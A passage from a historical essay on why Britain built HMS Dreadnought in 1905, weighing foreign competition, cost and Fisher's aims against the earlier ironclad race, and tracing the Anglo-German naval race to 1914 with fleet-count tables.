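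Finally, the first ironclads were unlikely to win a war on their own. They were poorly suited to long ocean voyages, so wooden battleships still had work to do. Dupuy de Lôme did promise that a single ironclad among wooden ships would be like a lion in a flock of sheep, and British guns could not pierce armour like the *Warrior*'s until late 1862. But Lambert thinks the French meant their ironclads mainly for attacks on dockyards such as Portsmouth, and the floating batteries they ordered for the same purpose in 1859 were not ready until 1862 and 1863. He credits British fortifications with removing this danger, but notes that little work on them was complete when Palmerston died in 1865. For the first few years, then, Britain's protection came mostly from the small number of French ships and from Napoleon's reluctance to fight.

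Waiting still had a drawback, because a leader can lose influence when its lead narrows, even if nobody attacks it. Lambert believes that naval weakness limited what Palmerston could do about Italian unification in 1859, before either Britain or France had an ironclad in service.

### Which conditions still held in 1905

In 1905 the Admiralty was still likely to get early warning. A battleship took years to build, legislatures voted the money in public, and the Admiralty now had a permanent intelligence department. But it had to watch several strong navies instead of mainly one, and it could discover how many ships a country had ordered more easily than what guns they would carry.

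Foreign industry had changed more. By 1905 the United States and Germany both made more steel than Britain, although British yards still built more than half of the world's merchant shipping. Britain also still built warships faster than its rivals. If a rival took three years to build a dreadnought, as the Americans did, Britain could have started six months later, taken twice the fourteen months Portsmouth needed for Dreadnought, and still finished first.

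It is less certain that Britain could have done this with a whole squadron, since building even one ship that fast had delayed the two *Lord Nelsons*. Britain also could not have repeated the conversions of 1861, because adding iron plates to an unfinished wooden ship was much simpler than rebuilding a steel battleship around new turrets and engines.

Outbuilding a rival had also become far more expensive. On Lambert's figures, four ironclads cost about £1 million in the early 1860s. Four ships like the *Dreadnought* would have cost about £7 million. Government income had grown since the 1860s, but not sevenfold, and ministers were trying to cut spending. An emergency programme would have been harder to fund, although a foreign dreadnought might have persuaded Parliament to pay for one, as the French ironclads did in 1861.

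The first foreign dreadnought would probably have been less dangerous to Britain than the *Gloire* was in 1860. A wooden battleship's guns could not pierce the *Gloire*'s armour, whereas a pre-dreadnought's heavy guns usually matched the *Dreadnought*'s in calibre. One or two fast foreign dreadnoughts would have been awkward opponents, but they would have faced dozens of British ships able to damage them. Britain had waited in 1858, when the ironclad threatened its existing ships more.

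This gives some support to the historian John Brooks's criticism of Fisher for abandoning the old policy. Fisher could have prepared a design and stockpiled guns and turrets without laying down a ship, much as the Admiralty had kept an ironclad design in reserve in 1858. That would have shortened Britain's response time without giving other navies a finished ship to copy. But Britain would have spent money on equipment that might sit unused.

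## Why Britain built the Dreadnought

Fisher's supporters could answer those who preferred the old policy of waiting by saying that another navy was about to build the same kind of ship. This explains Britain's decision only if foreign navies were close to building an all-big-gun battleship and the Admiralty acted for that reason, though the first could be true without the second.

### The foreign projects

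The idea was in print by 1903. Cuniberti presented his design in that year's *Jane's Fighting Ships* as the ideal battleship for the British fleet, and insisted that it needed enough speed to overtake an enemy and force a fight. In the same year, Lieutenant Homer Poundstone of the United States Navy proposed a battleship with twelve 11-inch guns in the journal of the US Naval Institute. Ross, in *HMS Dreadnought (1906)*, finds it inconceivable that Fisher missed either article. This is a fair inference from Fisher's enthusiasm for gunnery.

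Despite Cuniberti's article, his own country, Italy, did not lay down a dreadnought until 1909. In Britain, according to Matthew Wright, a naval historian who writes for Navy General Board, the designer Philip Watts and his assistant J. H. Narbeth also sketched ships with uniform heavy guns in November 1902 and August 1903.

The United States came closest to building one. In March 1905 Congress authorised two battleships of no more than 16,000 tons, which became the *South Carolina* and the *Michigan*. Their designers put eight 12-inch guns along the centreline, with some turrets raised to fire over others, so all eight could fire to either side. This matched the *Dreadnought*'s broadside on a smaller hull. The National Interest's *The First Real Battleship* explains that the British distrusted raised turrets, and that American experiments with them had gone poorly. The American ships also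 kept piston engines and were about two and a half knots slower than the *Dreadnought*.

Japan laid the keel of the *Satsuma* in May 1905, five months before Britain laid the *Dreadnought*'s. It planned to give the ship twelve 12-inch guns but completed it with four 12-inch and twelve 10-inch guns. The finished ship resembled an enlarged *Lord Nelson*.

Historians disagree about when Germany began considering all-big-gun ships. Wright, citing the naval historian Dirk Nottelmann, reports that the German naval office had been considering them since 1904. John Brooks, in *Dreadnought* (2007), maintains that Germany would not consider a design with more than four 11-inch guns until it heard about the British ship. Both could be right if the early German studies used smaller guns, and Ross mentions that German designers in the 1890s favoured battleships with many medium-calibre guns. Nottelmann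 also argues that the *Lord Nelson* class provoked the first German all-big-gun designs. If so, Germany's interest in the type was partly a reaction to ships that Britain had planned but not yet begun.

| Ship | Main guns | Ordered or authorised | Keel laid | Entered service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Dreadnought* (Britain) | ten 12-inch | 1905–06 budget | October 1905 | December 1906 |
| *Satsuma* (Japan) | planned: twelve 12-inch; completed: four 12-inch, twelve 10-inch | late 1904 | May 1905 | March 1910 |
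| *South Carolina* and *Michigan* (United States) | eight 12-inch | March 1905 | December 1906 | early 1910 |
| *Nassau* (Germany) | twelve 11-inch | 1906 | July 1907 | October 1909 |

Several navies were moving towards the same kind of ship, as Fisher's defenders say, but none was moving quickly. The first foreign dreadnought entered service almost three years after the British one, and Germany designed it knowing that the *Dreadnought* existed.

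### What the Admiralty knew in early 1905

The Admiralty made its main choices before any of these ships was under construction. According to Norman Friedman's history of British battleships, quoted in *The Development of HMS Dreadnought*, Fisher asked Watts for a fast battleship with uniform armament almost as soon as he took office. Narbeth's reply is dated 22 November 1904. The Committee on Designs reported in March 1905, the same month Congress voted for the American ships and two months before Japan laid the *Satsuma*'s keel. At that point the Admiralty had articles, attachés' reports and some knowledge of what foreign designers were discussing, but no foreign ship as evidence.

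Arthur Marder, the American historian whose work shaped the subject for decades, thought this was enough. In the U.S. Naval Institute's *Admiral Sir John Fisher* (1942), he argued that every sign in 1904 and 1905 pointed to the all-big-gun ship as the next battleship. Fisher knew the Americans were planning such ships, and the Germans and Japanese were seriously considering them. 1914-1918-online adds that Italy's plans had also reached the Admiralty.

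Herwig, in *New Course*, gives most weight to Japan, saying that its decision to begin two 20,000-ton ships "naturally affected" Fisher's. The timing is possible, since Japan ordered the *Satsuma* in late 1904. But Fisher had already asked for a 21-knot battleship with uniform guns in a paper he circulated in May 1904, so he could not have got the idea from Japan's decision, though it could have encouraged him.

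The Admiralty could not have known that Japan would finish the *Satsuma* with guns of two sizes, or that the Americans would take five years to finish a ship after Congress voted for it. Marder also believed that Germany could by then build warships about as fast as Britain. A cautious officer in early 1905 might reasonably have expected a foreign all-big-gun ship at sea in 1908. Brooks, however, lists inaccurate intelligence among the faults of Fisher's policy.

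### How long Britain could have waited

The actual dates give one estimate of how long Britain could have waited. Ross puts the normal time for building a large British warship at two years, so Britain could have laid its first keel in early 1908, more than two years later than it did, and still matched the American ships of early 1910. Counting the *Nassau* shortens the wait to two years, but Germany might not have built that ship without the British example.

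The estimate is much shorter if Japan had kept to its original plan for the *Satsuma* and hurried to finish the ship in three years, in May 1908. At the normal pace of building, Britain would then have had to start its own ship by May 1906, only seven months after it started the *Dreadnought*. At the pace Portsmouth actually achieved, Britain could have waited until March 1907. An officer who took this Japanese schedule seriously had little reason to wait long.

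Japan, however, had been Britain's ally since 1902, and relations with the United States were good, so the two countries closest to building an all-big-gun ship were among those Britain was least likely to fight. Germany, which worried the Admiralty more, was further behind. Britain had also settled its colonial disputes with France in 1904, and Japan was destroying the Russian fleet. Brooks takes this as evidence that Britain's position was strong and improving, so it had no need to gamble.

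If Britain had waited and stopped building battleships completely, its yards might have lost some of their ability to build quickly, which depended on regular orders. Ross points out that the Admiralty would have been under pressure to order something, and the only other design available was the *Lord Nelson*. Brooks thinks another gradual improvement on the older type would have left Britain perfectly safe and delayed the next stage of the naval race.

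Ross replies that building more *Lord Nelsons* would have made little sense once the Admiralty had ordered the *Invincible* class, the first battlecruisers, which were much faster and carried twice as many 12-inch guns. That is true, but the battlecruisers were another of Fisher's innovations, so someone who wanted Britain to wait could have objected to them as well.

### An inevitable ship

Besides citing reports from abroad, Marder argued that the *Dreadnought* followed from changes in weapons that affected every navy. Reginald Bacon, one of the officers closest to Fisher, set out the reasoning in a list that Weapons and Warfare reproduces. Bacon starts from torpedoes and long-range gunnery, and adds that finding the range took salvoes from at least eight matching guns. He thought these should be the heaviest available because they did the most damage.

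By that reasoning, even a navy with no rivals would have had reason to prefer the new ship to a *Lord Nelson*. But torpedoes and long-range gunnery were available to every navy, so it was also reasonable to expect others to reach the same conclusion. This is the strongest part of Marder's case for inevitability, but it provides much less evidence about timing. Four navies were exploring the idea by 1904, which does not show that any of them would have finished a ship before 1910.

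Ross cites Marder's later five-volume history as the standard statement of the view that Britain built the *Dreadnought* to contain Germany. In 1942, however, Marder had insisted that the design had nothing to do with deterring Germany. He dismissed the popular theory that Fisher had wanted a ship too big for the Kiel Canal, so that Germany would have to widen it. He wrote that Germany did not come up, "even indirectly", in any of the papers on the ship's origins. He described the considerations as purely technical, reinforced by Japan's naval war with Russia and by reports that foreign navies were considering the same type.

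Marder's two positions can be reconciled, because a government can station its ships with one enemy in mind and still choose their guns for technical reasons. Fisher was moving the fleet closer to home in these years, and Marder calculated that this made three-quarters of Britain's battleships readily available against Germany. But if Germany really was absent from the design papers, fear of a German dreadnought in particular can hardly have produced the ship.

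Marder worked with incomplete records. Navy General Board notes that the government kept cabinet papers closed for fifty years, and that the Admiralty showed him only some of its files. Fisher's own papers, about 6,000 items, had no full index until the late 1960s. From the 1970s onwards, historians usually called the revisionists used the newly available records to argue that Fisher had wanted something quite different from a fleet of dreadnoughts.

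### Innovation as a way to save money

Jon Sumida's explanation, in *In Defence of Naval Supremacy* (1989), starts with the budget. Britain could no longer afford to build up-to-date ships in the numbers and varieties that its old methods required. Selborne told the admirals to stop designing an ideal fleet and then asking for the money, and instead to start with one sovereign, a gold coin worth a pound, and see how much fighting value they could get from it. Fisher shared this aim, believing that Britain's economic health depended on the savings and that new technology could let Britain make them without giving up naval supremacy.

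A fleet with one size of heavy gun saves money because it needs fewer kinds of shell and spare part, and its crews can all learn the same drill. In 1904 Fisher proposed cutting the navy to four main types of vessel: a 21-knot battleship, a 25-knot armoured cruiser, a 36-knot destroyer and an ocean-going submarine. He struck 154 old ships off the effective list and used their crews to keep better ships in reserve ready for war.

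A sudden innovation could also save Britain money by disrupting other navies' plans. If Britain launches a much better battleship while a rival has several under construction, the rival can either finish ships that are already second-rate or stop to redesign them, which takes time and may require new turrets and larger docks. Either way, the rival's programme produces less than planned, and Britain can order fewer ships for a while without becoming weaker. Suppose the next two largest navies together start four battleships a year and lose one year to redesign. If Britain wants only to match them, it can also build four fewer, saving nearly £7 million at the *Dreadnought*'s price.

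Such a calculation might help explain why Fisher cared so much about building the ship quickly. Ross thinks he may have hoped to "stun his rivals into hesitation" by finishing it in little more than a year. If Fisher did reason this way, devaluing existing battleships was one of his aims. Foreign governments would lose money on ships they had only just ordered, while Britain had the shipyards to replace its own faster than anyone else.

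But the saving comes only once. After rivals have redesigned their ships, they can build at the old rate, and Britain has to match them again. Britain also has the most old ships to replace. To keep saving money, it would have to keep making leaps that others could not quickly copy, or persuade them to stop competing. A rival might instead see the new type as its chance to catch up and spend more. Brooks criticises Fisher's team for promoting the rivalry it wanted to avoid by building a ship that other navies, especially Germany's, had to respond to.

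There was also a technical risk that the turbines would fail, which would have lost Britain the price of a ship and perhaps two years. The battlecruisers depended on a even less certain technology, a mechanical calculator that the inventor Arthur Pollen was developing to work out the course of a moving target. Their armour was thin, so Fisher was counting on the calculator to help them hit an enemy from too far away for it to hit back. If it arrived late or worked badly, the ships would be in danger from any enemy with heavy guns.

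If a navy advertises how much better its new ships are, politicians may also approve fewer of them. The Admiralty asked for four large ships in 1906–07. According to Navy General Board, a protest by 120 Liberal members of Parliament led the government to cut the number to three. The next year the cabinet at first allowed two.

Fisher's papers offer some support for the financial explanation. Wright finds that Fisher treated cost-effectiveness as the *Dreadnought*'s main advantage in a policy summary he assembled in January 1907. The ship was already in service by then and a new government was looking for economies, so Fisher had good reason to stress that point. The 1904 scheme is better evidence because he wrote it before he had a ship to defend, and in it he also recommended uniform guns as a way to save money.

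In 1991 Charles Fairbanks agreed that economy mattered but focused more on guns and cruisers. Since the 1890s France had been building fast armoured cruisers to attack British merchant ships, and the British ships meant to stop them had become enormous and expensive. Ross summarises Fairbanks as arguing that Fisher wanted to combine the best features of battleships and cruisers in one fast general-purpose ship, and to simplify its guns and ammunition. Fairbanks regarded the *Dreadnought* as a by-product of this effort and the *Invincible* as the real revolution.

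Fairbanks denied that foreign competition was the motive. Ross thinks this goes too far, though he agrees that the world's leading navy was unlikely to be merely reacting to others. Fairbanks's own explanation also includes a foreign threat, the French cruisers that Britain had to be able to catch. But those cruisers were already at sea, and Britain would have had to counter them even if no other country had ever considered an all-big-gun battleship.

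### A fleet without battleships

Nicholas Lambert (not the Lambert who wrote about the ironclad race) took the revisionist argument further in *Sir John Fisher's Naval Revolution* (1999). In his account, Fisher wanted submarines and other torpedo craft to make the waters around Britain too dangerous for an invading fleet. This would free large ships to protect the empire and its trade, which squadrons of battlecruisers could do from bases at home. These two comparatively cheap forces would replace the battle fleet, the armoured cruisers and the many small cruisers scattered overseas.

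Fisher wrote as though battleships were finished. In January 1904 he predicted that within a few years submarines would make it impossible for any fleet to remain in the Mediterranean or the English Channel. In May he asked what use battleships were "as we have hitherto known them" and answered "NONE!" The navy announced plans for four armoured cruisers, later reduced to three, and only one battleship for 1905–06.

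Fisher thought little of battleships, so his rush to build one needs explaining. Ross suggests that the *Dreadnought* was a technology demonstrator, meant to prove turbines and uniform heavy guns before the battlecruisers arrived. A battleship was more likely to convince people who measured naval power in battleships. Fisher also knew that the public and the government would go on wanting battleships for several years, so he had reason to make them as fast and powerful as he could. When he had attacked battleships, Selborne had replied that the Japanese, who were then winning a naval war, did not seem to agree.

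Ross's third suggestion concerns the shipyards. The navy had designed the *Dreadnought* itself, so a navy yard could build it, and Fisher knew Portsmouth well and could hurry the work there. The *Invincible* came from a private firm, Armstrong-Whitworth, over which he had less control, and labour disputes later delayed it by at least three months.

This explains much, including why the Admiralty ordered just one battleship and waited for its trials. The evidence for Fisher's intentions is weaker. Ross cites a 1908 letter in which Fisher recalled being outvoted when he wanted to go straight to the battlecruiser, but by then he had spent two years defending his decisions. The same 1904 paper that called battleships useless also included a fast battleship among the four types the navy should build. If the plan was to make the battlecruiser look like the future, it failed badly, because the first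 one was not ready for trials until the autumn of 1908, when the *Dreadnought* had already been famous for two years.

Wright explains the contradictions differently. He believes Fisher was working towards a fast battleship, with a battleship's guns and armour and a cruiser's speed. Fisher had been sketching similar ships since 1900, when a dockyard designer at Malta helped him with an imaginary ship called HMS *Untakeable*. According to Navy General Board, it would have made at least 21 knots and carried four 10-inch and twelve 7.5-inch guns. So Fisher wanted speed before he wanted uniform heavy guns. Even in 1904 he preferred 9.2-inch or 10-inch guns, and he accepted 12-inch guns after his advisers made a detailed technical case for them.

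### Doubts about the revisionists

*The Cavalry of the Fleet* (Peeks, 2015) called the revisionist approach of Sumida and Nicholas Lambert the standard for the time being, while noting that it had come under attack. Critics mainly object to how the revisionists use evidence.

In *Naval History by Conspiracy Theory*, Seligmann argues that revisionists often treat an Admiralty paper that contradicts their theory as propaganda Fisher wrote to mislead someone. When they can find no paper that supports the theory, he says, they suggest that somebody destroyed it. Seligmann accepts that Fisher tailored his arguments to his audience and that only about 2 per cent of the Admiralty's registered files survive. But the Admiralty kept indexes of its files, including those it later threw away, so a historian who believes an important document has vanished can usually check whether it ever existed.

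The criticism most weakens the theory that submarines were to replace battleships in home waters. Fisher later created a Home Fleet of mainly the newest battleships and based it on the North Sea coast. The war plans of 1907 relied on large ships to defeat a German attack, with destroyers off the German coast to give warning. Nicholas Lambert argued that these were not real war plans, partly because they left out the strategy he believed Fisher had adopted. Seligmann calls this reasoning circular, which seems right.

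Some of the revisionists' case still stands. Fisher's use of the fleet in 1907 is indirect evidence of his intentions in 1904, since he may have changed his mind or lost an argument in between. The pressure on the budget is also much better documented than any secret strategy, and the evidence for it does not depend on reading official papers as deliberately misleading.

Seligmann has also tried to restore Germany to the explanation. *Eugene Rasor's Bibliography* lists a 2008 article by Seligmann whose title connects both the *Dreadnought* and the *Invincible* with "the Threat from Germany". Marder had similarly said that the battlecruiser was meant to catch German merchant ships or armoured cruisers that attacked British trade. But anyone who argues that the *Dreadnought* itself was built with Germany in mind has to explain why Marder found no sign of Germany in the design papers.

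Christopher Bell and Nicholas Lambert have had a long and bad-tempered dispute, part of which Capet summarises. It began with an article by Bell about Winston Churchill's time in charge of the Admiralty, from 1911, so the dispute bears more on whether Fisher's ideas lasted after he left office than on why Britain laid down a battleship in 1905.

### A reason at the time or a later defence

Another decision by the same Admiralty helps test how much foreign competition mattered. In late 1905, before the *Dreadnought* was launched, Fisher set up a committee to consider the next year's ships. On 2 December Watts produced a sketch known as X4, with ten 12-inch guns, armour like the *Dreadnought*'s and a speed of 24 knots. Fisher could point to foreign competition to support the design. He circulated a French parliamentary report that called existing battleship speeds "absolutely insufficient",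 and he later wrote that 21 knots gave little margin over what foreign battleships might achieve.

The committee rejected X4 because it did not want to make the *Dreadnought* obsolete "until we possess sufficient superiority in modern Armoured Vessels over other countries", as Navy General Board quotes it. This was the old argument for waiting, now made by officers Fisher had chosen himself. The committee also objected that X4 needed triple gun turrets, which Britain did not have, and that the Admiralty could build only three such ships for the price of four *Dreadnoughts*.

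The possibility that a rival would get there first could be used to argue for both the *Dreadnought* and X4, but only the *Dreadnought* was built. The obvious difference is cost. The *Dreadnought*'s official price of £1.68 million was only 12 per cent above even a low contemporary estimate of £1.5 million for a *Lord Nelson*, though Ross reports that Sir William White, a former director of naval construction, thought the official figure far too low. X4 would have cost about a third more than the *Dreadnought*. The fear of being overtaken seems to have mattered when the technical case was strong and the extra cost looked manageable, but it was not enough on its own to get a much more expensive design built.

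The Admiralty ordered only one dreadnought in 1905, which suggests the same thing. If it had expected a hostile navy to have one within two or three years, it would probably have wanted several of its own as soon as possible. Instead, it built one very quickly and then waited to see how the ship performed, as a navy might with an experiment.

Little of this reasoning was public at the time. In April 1905 the Liberal leader, Sir Henry Campbell-Bannerman, asked whether the Admiralty still meant to withhold the design committee's report and even its terms of reference. He was told that it did, "in the interests of the service" (Hansard, 1905). The public argument therefore came after the decision, when critics accused Fisher of throwing away Britain's enormous lead in battleships. According to the U.S. Naval Institute article, Fisher never denied that the new ship restarted the competition.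 Marder defended him by arguing that it was going to restart anyway.

That defence had some basis in fact. Fisher and his advisers knew about foreign interest in the type, and it probably made them more confident and less willing to delay. But it better explains why they expected dreadnoughts to come eventually than why they began one in October 1905. The gunnery argument, the need to save money and Fisher's impatience for faster ships explain more of the timing. He had been pursuing a fast battleship since 1900, and seems unlikely to have dropped the idea even if he had been told that the Americans would not be ready until 1910.

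## What the Dreadnought did to Britain's lead

Britain stayed ahead in battleships from 1906 until war broke out in August 1914, as 1914-1918-online notes, but for a short time it had almost no lead in the new type. At the end of 1908 it had ten dreadnoughts and battlecruisers finished or under construction, to Germany's nine. Two years earlier, Britain had nearly twice as many battleships of all ages as Germany. The *Dreadnought* explains only part of why the lead shrank. Britain was also ordering fewer ships, and Germany had decided to build a large fleet long before it heard of the *Dreadnought*.

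### The fleets from 1906 to 1914

In September 1906, shortly before the *Dreadnought*'s trials, The Lyttelton Times' *Naval Supremacy* (1906) listed the battleships of the four leading naval powers, including those under construction. Britain had 51 first-class battleships, the United States 27, Germany 24 and France 17. With second-class and third-class ships added, the totals were 66, 38, 37 and 36. Britain had as many first-class battleships as the next two navies combined, but nine fewer than they had when the older classes were included.

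Britain had also been building more battleships than any other power. Hansard's *Naval Construction* records that Britain completed 348,385 tons of battleships in the six years to March 1906, more than Russia (164,726) and Germany (143,122) together. Britain paid about £73 a ton, while Germany paid about £92. But the same answer to Parliament listed six battleships under construction in each of Britain, Germany and France, so Britain's advantage in new ships was shrinking before Germany began a dreadnought.

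The table compares Britain and Germany, the two countries that soon dominated the competition. It uses the building dates in Sondhaus and counts dreadnoughts and battlecruisers together, each from the month its keel was laid. The British figures include two battlecruisers that Australia and New Zealand paid for. The German figures leave out the *Blücher*, a hybrid that Germany did not count among the new ships. The ratios show the number of British ships per German ship, including those still under construction. The last column adds the older first-class battleships of 1906, 50 British and 24 German. It assumes that neither navy retired any, so it overstates their number in later years.

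| Date | Finished (Britain, Germany) | Finished or building (Britain, Germany) | Ratio, new types only | Ratio with older battleships |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 1906 | 0, 0 | 4, 0 | – | 2.25 |
| End of 1907 | 1, 0 | 9, 4 | 2.25 | 2.11 |
| End of 1908 | 4, 0 | 10, 9 | 1.11 | 1.82 |
| End of 1909 | 8, 2 | 16, 11 | 1.45 | 1.89 |
| End of 1912 | 21, 14 | 34, 23 | 1.48 | 1.79 |
| End of July 1914 | 29, 18 | 42, 26 | 1.62 | 1.84 |

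Other counts differ slightly. Ross dates the *Invincible*'s completion to March 1909, a year later than Sondhaus does, which would reduce the British figure for 1908 to three. Bönker's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015) gives Britain 45 ships in 1914 and Germany 26, probably because it includes ships that Britain took over from foreign buyers. For the older fleets, The Colonist's *British and German Ship-Building* (1909) cites an official return for March 1908 that listed 59 British and 34 German battleships, a ratio of 1.74.

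Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the German naval office, accepted a common belief of the time that a fleet two-thirds the size of its opponent's had an even chance of winning. By that standard, Britain needed a ratio above 1.5. Its ratio in new ships, finished or under construction, was below 1.5 at the end of 1908, 1909 and 1912, but its ratio with older battleships included never fell below 1.5.

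Britain was well ahead in ships ready to fight in the first years. Germany had no finished dreadnought until October 1909, and at the end of 1910 it had five to Britain's ten. Germany came closest in October 1912, when it had 14 to Britain's 18. Three more British ships entered service the next month.

### Complaints in Britain

Admiral Sir Frederick Richards, the navy's senior officer for much of the 1890s, complained that the Admiralty had in effect scrapped the whole British fleet when it was at its strongest. Sir George Clarke, secretary of the committee that advised the cabinet on defence, thought Britain should never lead in ship design, but should follow other navies with something better. This was Sir Baldwin Walker's rule from the days of the *Gloire*.

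Sir William White, the former director of naval construction, was more worried about how the Admiralty had built the ship. In an article of April 1906, summarised by Ross, he argued that Portsmouth could have worked so fast only by using parts that the navy had already bought for other ships. He said that the disruption would spread to other yards and that the Admiralty could not build another ship as quickly. White was right that the pace was exceptional, as no later British ship in Sondhaus's list matched the *Dreadnought*'s fourteen months.

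White also thought the secrecy was pointless because nobody could hide such a large ship from foreign experts, and only the British public was left guessing. James Thursfield, the naval correspondent of *The Times*, generally supported Fisher but wanted a public debate on the design before the navy spent more on it.

Lord Brassey, who published a well-known naval yearbook, objected to the trend towards big ships. He calculated that Britain could have three medium-sized battleships for the price of two large ones, and that the three would carry more guns in total. His objection was reasonable given the risk of losing an expensive ship to a torpedo or a mine, but it was weaker if crews could not hit anything at long range with guns of several sizes.

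The most alarming criticism came from H. W. Wilson, the editor of the Navy League's journal. In 1906 he warned that unless Britain built more dreadnoughts than planned, Germany would have more of them by 1908 and Britain would have lost command of the sea. The New Zealand Herald's *Britain's Naval Supremacy* (1906) objected that Wilson had left out all of Britain's existing battleships, as if the contest had started afresh with the *Dreadnought*, and that he seemed to expect Germany to build six dreadnoughts faster than any foreign country had ever built one.

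Wilson was nearly right about ships begun, where the totals were ten and nine, but badly wrong about finished ships, since Germany had none in 1908. The newspaper expected Britain to have four dreadnoughts in service by the end of 1907, but Britain had only one.

### Fisher's reply

In *Secret History*, a 1907 letter to King Edward VII that he later published, Fisher argued that the ship had hurt Germany more than Britain. He said that by March 1907 Germany had not laid down a single dreadnought, and had not begun any battleship or large cruiser for eighteen months. He described Germany as "paralysed". Its admirals, he said, had realised that their existing battleships lacked gun power and that they would have to copy the British ship, but their harbours and the Kiel Canal were too shallow for one.

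The canal let the German fleet move between the Baltic and the North Sea without sailing around Denmark. Fisher put the cost of enlarging it and dredging the harbours at £12.5 million, enough to buy about seven *Dreadnoughts*. Germany's whole naval budget for 1907–08 was £13.9 million. Fisher also claimed that the dredging would help Britain, because British battleships had until then sat too deep in the water to get close to the German coast.

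The German building dates support his main claim. Germany laid its first dreadnought keels in June 1907, and those of the *Nassau* and the *Westfalen* in July and August. The money for these two had been available since April 1906. Sondhaus gives no starting date for the *Blücher*, a large cruiser from the same year's programme, so his list can't confirm that Germany began nothing at all for eighteen months.

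Fisher's comparison of the two fleets was less fair. He gave Britain ten dreadnoughts and battlecruisers "built and building" and Germany none. The British figure must have included ships that Parliament had approved but no yard had started, because Britain had begun only eight when he wrote the letter in the autumn of 1907. The German figure was several months out of date, and Germany had begun four by the time he wrote. Counting only ships begun, Britain led eight to none in March and eight to four in September.

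Fisher (1919) exaggerated more in *Memories*, recalling that in March 1908 Britain had seven dreadnoughts "fit to fight" and Germany had none. Britain then had one, or two if Sondhaus's date for the *Invincible* is right.

Fisher wanted Britain to use this advantage, and in 1908 he urged the king to have the navy attack the German fleet at Kiel, as Nelson had attacked the Danes at Copenhagen. A temporary lead is worth most to a country willing to fight while it lasts, but the British government had no intention of attacking. The head start mainly gave Britain a delay in German building and a few years of smaller naval budgets. Naval spending fell from £38.5 million in the last Unionist budget to £34.3 million in 1907–08, though Fisher's other economies and the new Liberal government's cuts also contributed.

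### What Germany had already planned

Germany's naval expansion had been under way for several years when Fisher took office. A law of 1898 provided for 19 battleships, and a second law in 1900 doubled the number to 38. By passing laws instead of voting money each year, the Reichstag, the German parliament, made the programme hard to cut later. Tirpitz wanted a fleet large enough that Britain would have to treat Germany as an equal world power. The yards settled into building three large ships a year.

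The law of 1906 added six large cruisers to this plan. Tirpitz (1920), in *England and the German Fleet*, points out that he had asked for the same six in 1900 and the Reichstag had refused them. Tirpitz was defending himself after a lost war and had reason to play down his part in the rivalry. But the cruisers were in his 1900 proposal, so the *Dreadnought* can't be the reason he wanted them.

The *Dreadnought* did change what Germany built. In March 1906 Tirpitz told the Reichstag that future battleships would displace 18,000 tons, compared with 13,200 for the largest German battleships then afloat. According to The Spectator (1906), he cited the *Dreadnought* as proof that battleships needed heavier armament and said that the German navy "must follow suit". The Reichstag approved two such battleships and a large cruiser for the first year, along with money to enlarge the Kiel Canal. Historians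 disagree about whether Germany had considered such ships before it heard of the British one, so it is unclear when Germany would have reached a similar design on its own.

The causes of the 1908 law are harder to separate. The law shortened the official life of a battleship from 25 years to 20, so that Germany would replace its old ships sooner, and raised the building rate to four large ships a year until 1911. The Kaiser and the Navy League, a pressure group, had demanded a shorter service life in 1905–06. Tirpitz resisted at the time and even offered to resign, because he feared that a bigger programme would provoke a war and be more than the navy could absorb. By the summer of 1907 the parties in the Reichstag were competing to support a bigger programme.

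So the idea of replacing battleships five years early did not come from the *Dreadnought*, but early replacement is much easier to justify when the new ship is far better. Tirpitz wrote that the new type had "shaken the confidence in older vessels". The 1908 law also turned the planned large cruisers into battlecruisers modelled on Fisher's. This raised the number of capital ships in the German plan from 38 to 58, an increase due more to the *Invincible* than to the *Dreadnought*.

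Tirpitz also blamed British threats. In February 1905 Arthur Lee, a junior minister at the Admiralty, said in a speech that the navy could strike before the other side had read in the newspapers that war had been declared. Britain was also concentrating its ships in home waters. Both happened before Britain laid down the *Dreadnought* and would have alarmed Germany even if Britain had gone on building *Lord Nelsons*.

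Germany would therefore have built a large battle fleet in any case, at three ships a year and perhaps four. But without the new type, Britain's older battleships would have kept their full value. If both countries had begun the same numbers of conventional ships, Britain's lead at the end of 1908 would have been roughly 1.8 to 1, as in the last column of the table, instead of 1.1 to 1. By 1914 the difference between the two ratios would have been much smaller.

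### The 1909 scare

Most of the British decline in 1908 came from ordering fewer ships. Lord Cawdor, the last Unionist First Lord, had recommended four new capital ships a year. The Liberals took office in December 1905, wanted money for old-age pensions, and ordered three, three and then two. If they had followed Cawdor's advice, Britain would have had 16 ships from the four budgets up to 1908–09 to Germany's nine. That is a ratio of 1.78, the same as the ratio for battleships of all classes in 1906.

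The *Dreadnought* is still partly to blame, because it made these cuts both easier and more dangerous. Britain's head start was reassuring, and Fisher and the Admiralty accepted two ships for 1908–09 partly because Britain already had nine of the new type to Germany's four. But a year with few new ships now mattered more than it had when Britain was adding to a fleet of fifty. Germany laid four keels between October and December 1908, before Britain laid its two in January and February 1909.

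By then British intelligence was reporting that German yards had started work on the next year's ships before the money was due. In January 1909 the foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told the German ambassador that Germany would have at least 13 of the new ships by 1912, and possibly 17 or 21. The yards had indeed begun collecting material early for two ships, but they laid only the *Oldenburg*'s keel early, and only by a month.

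The cabinet split over how many ships to build. Reginald McKenna, the First Lord, had asked for six, but he and Fisher now wanted eight. David Lloyd George, the chancellor, and Winston Churchill, then the trade minister, would accept no more than four. The cabinet settled on four at once and four more by April 1910 if German building made them necessary. The opposition's slogan was "we want eight, and we won't wait". Tirpitz told the Reichstag on 17 March that Germany would have only 13 ships, and not until late 1912, but by then few people in Britain believed him. In July Parliament approved the second four, partly because Italy and Austria-Hungary were also starting to build dreadnoughts.

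Britain then showed its shipbuilding capacity by laying all eight keels between July 1909 and May 1910, and those of the Australian and New Zealand ships in June. By Sondhaus's dates, Germany laid two in the same twelve months. By the spring of 1911 Britain had 27 ships finished or building and Germany had 17.

This capacity came from building many ships at once, since Britain built each one only a little faster than Germany did. The eight ships took 27 months on average, and Germany's first four had taken about 31. British gun factories could supply enough heavy guns for at most eight dreadnoughts a year, so Britain could not have recovered in a single year if it had fallen further behind.

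The forecasts were far too high. Arthur Balfour, the leader of the opposition, had predicted 21 German ships by the spring of 1912, and Asquith 17. At the end of March 1912 Germany had nine in service and Britain had fifteen. Britain's fifteen included none of the second four ships, the first of which entered service in April. If Asquith's estimate had been right, Britain would have been behind in the period the programme was meant to cover, because the compromise had postponed half of it.

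The extra ships mattered later. Without them, Britain's margin in October 1912 would have been 16 to 14. At the outbreak of war it would have been 25 to 18, a ratio of 1.39, less than the 3 to 2 that Tirpitz's theory required.

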